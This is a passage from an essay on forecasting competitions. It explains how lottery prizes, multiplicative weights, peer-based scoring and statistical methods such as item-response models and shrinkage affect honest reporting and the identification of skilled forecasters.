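If the prize goes to the best score, the forecaster with the right answer can lose every time. In a lottery where a better score raises the chance of winning, that forecaster has the best chance. Forecasters' reports affect their chances only through their own scores, so they do best by maximizing their expected score, which means reporting honestly. Their attitudes to risk don't matter because there is only one prize to win or lose.

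The lottery encourages honest forecasts but is not very selective. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, which is 2% in a field of 100. In that field, someone whose Brier score is 0.05 better than the average of the others has a 1.05% chance instead of 1%, which adds $5 to their expected winnings from a $10,000 prize. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes the same trade-off in lottery prizes generally. If the chances are too equal, nobody has much reason to work hard, and if they favor the top scorers too strongly, forecasters again have an incentive to gamble.

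With several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning over all of them, which is equivalent to picking one event at random and holding its lottery. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if a single election affects every event, but with *n* forecasters the best one's chance of winning never rises above 2/*n*.

A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster almost certainly wins. But if the events share a hidden factor, the gambler who guessed it correctly will win the most lotteries over many events. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can guarantee finding the best forecaster however the events are related.

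I-ELF also needs a great many events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) compares one perfect forecaster with rivals who are always certain and always wrong. Ranking by Brier score would identify the perfect forecaster after one question. In I-ELF, with 99 such rivals and 1,000 questions, the perfect forecaster should win about 20 points and the luckiest rival about 19.

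They proposed a compromise known as multiplicative weights. The organizer again draws the winner at random, but each forecaster's chance is proportional to e^(η × total score), where η is a small number. If η is below 1/4, every sensible forecaster will report within 4η of their true belief. Their proofs give a number of independent questions that is enough to pick, with 95% confidence, a forecaster whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best:

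| Forecasters | Best score wins, if everyone is honest | Multiplicative weights | I-ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,520 | 166,000 | 444,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,440 | 258,000 | 68 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests may need far fewer questions. Still, the compromise gives better forecasters only a slight advantage on a short record. The figures for multiplicative weights use η = 0.0025, which keeps reports within one percentage point of forecasters' true beliefs. At that setting, a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.05 better than a rival's after 100 questions is only 1.3% more likely than the rival to win the prize. A larger η would favor better forecasters more strongly but allow more dishonesty.

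Srinivasan and colleagues, whose own proposal follows, know of no significant competition that has used either method. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, commented under Sempere's post that the company had tried rewards based on chance and that they seemed "somewhat helpful", but gave no figures.

### Scoring forecasters against the best of their peers

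Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, wanted a contest with no lottery. They argue that the problem comes from scoring probabilities against noisy outcomes, and prove that if an organizer could score forecasters against the true probabilities, honest reporting would be an equilibrium under fairly common assumptions, even with a single prize.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the method estimates them from the other forecasters. To score one person on one question, it finds the other forecasters who were most accurate on the other questions and averages their answers to this one. The person's score is the squared difference between their forecast and that average. Suppose an event with a true chance of 5% happens, after a good forecaster said 6% and the best peers averaged 4%. The forecaster's Brier score would be 0.88, while their score under this method would be 0.0004.

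Researchers tested a new score on two human contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored everyone on between 5 and 40 questions and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on ten others. The new score predicted it substantially better than the usual one in both contests. The best setting used roughly the top 5% of forecasters, though the exact share made little difference.

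The test has the same weakness as the random split of Polymarket events, because both groups of questions came from the same contest. The method also assumes that questions are independent, and a shared factor can badly distort its results. In the hidden-coin contest, if the coin is heads and some gamblers have backed each side, the most accurate peers are those who backed heads. The method then treats two-thirds as the right answer to every toss and penalizes the honest forecaster each time. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest applying the method separately to each cluster of related questions, but that does not help when one event affects all the questions.

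The method also penalizes a forecaster who knows more than the best peers. If those peers forecast 10%, an insider forecasts 90%, and the event happens, the insider still gets a poor score of 0.64. The method's incentives are uncertain too, because Srinivasan and colleagues could not analyze its final version directly, and past data cannot show how people would respond to it.

### Paying everyone by score

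Paying each forecaster according to a proper score avoids most of these problems, since payment doesn't depend on rank. This kind of payment is rare outside laboratories. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* explains that one large prize attracts more publicity, costs less to administer and is sometimes legally simpler.

Paying every forecaster by Brier score also spends a lot of money on people who know nothing. If a contest pays $100 times one minus the Brier score, someone who answers 50% to everything earns $75 a question, while a skilled forecaster with an average score of 0.20 earns an average of $80.

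An organizer could pay forecasters only for improvement on a benchmark, but those who did worse would owe money. Forgiving these debts restores the incentive to gamble. Suppose a forecaster agrees with a benchmark of 50%. An honest report earns nothing. A report of 100% improves on the benchmark by 0.25 if the event happens and falls short by 0.75 if it does not. With losses forgiven, the expected reward for reporting 100% is 0.125. As with the hedge fund's bonus, the forecaster shares in gains but not in losses.

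### Estimating skill from the same record

Someone who already has a set of forecasts can't change the incentives but can analyze the scores more carefully.

The first improvement is to compare forecasters only on questions that both answered. Suppose events have a true probability of 80%, and one forecaster reports 80% while another reports 70%. The forecaster who reports 80% should score 0.01 better on average. On shared questions, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.08 per question, so it takes 256 independent questions to reach a *t*-statistic of 2. If they answer different questions, the luck in their scores no longer cancels, and each needs more than 3,300 questions.

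Comparing forecasters on the same questions also removes the benefit of avoiding hard ones. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), so someone averaging 0.16 expects to worsen that average by answering any question they put between 20% and 80%. Sempere suggests requiring everyone to answer every question, or filling the gaps with the crowd's forecast.

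Item-response models, which come from educational testing, can compare forecasters who share only some questions. They estimate each person's skill and each question's difficulty together, so beating a strong field on a hard question counts for more than a good score on an easy one. Many versions also estimate how well each question separates strong from weak forecasters, and give the most weight to the questions that do this best.

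That last feature is dangerous when many questions depend on one event. If 60 of 100 questions depend on an election, the forecasters who backed the winner will do well on all 60, so the model may treat those questions as the best tests of skill. The answer is to add a separate luck term for each forecaster on each group of related questions, although someone still has to decide which questions belong together. The model can then treat a good run on the 60 election questions as partly the result of one correct guess.

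Skill estimates should also be shrunk toward the average, for the same reason as fund returns. Suppose forecasters' true Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the gap between one forecaster's score and the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each question. After 100 independent questions, the record gets half the weight, so a lead of 0.02 shrinks to 0.01. If the correlation between questions is 0.05, the 100 questions are only as informative as about 17 independent ones, so the record gets 14% of the weight and the lead shrinks to 0.003.

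### What a short record can still establish

Large differences in accuracy show up fairly soon. If one forecaster reports the true probability on even-odds questions and another misses by δ each time, the earlier formulas for a distorted report imply a *t*-statistic of 2 after 4/δ² independent questions:

| Size of the miss | Independent questions | Windows of 100 questions with a correlation of 0.05 |
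|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 44 | 3 |
| 20 points | 100 | 6 |
| 10 points | 400 | 24 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 96 |

A short record can distinguish a good forecaster from a very poor one, but not the best from the second best. Detecting even the 30-point difference takes three windows if the questions are related, and that count assumes that luck in one window is independent of luck in the others.

Overconfidence can show up sooner. If a forecaster gives 99% to ten unrelated events and two of them don't happen, the probabilities were almost certainly too high. If each event really had a 99% chance, two or more would fail to happen only about one time in 230. That conclusion holds wherever the forecaster ranks.

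Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent can reveal some gambles before any outcome is known. In the student loan example, a forecaster who gives each candidate a 50% chance, and who forecasts 90% if the Republican wins and 30% if the Republican loses, must forecast 60% overall. An overall forecast of 90% would reveal the gamble. The forecaster could make it consistent with the conditional forecasts only by putting the Republican's chance at 100%, which would show readers that the whole record depends on a Republican win.
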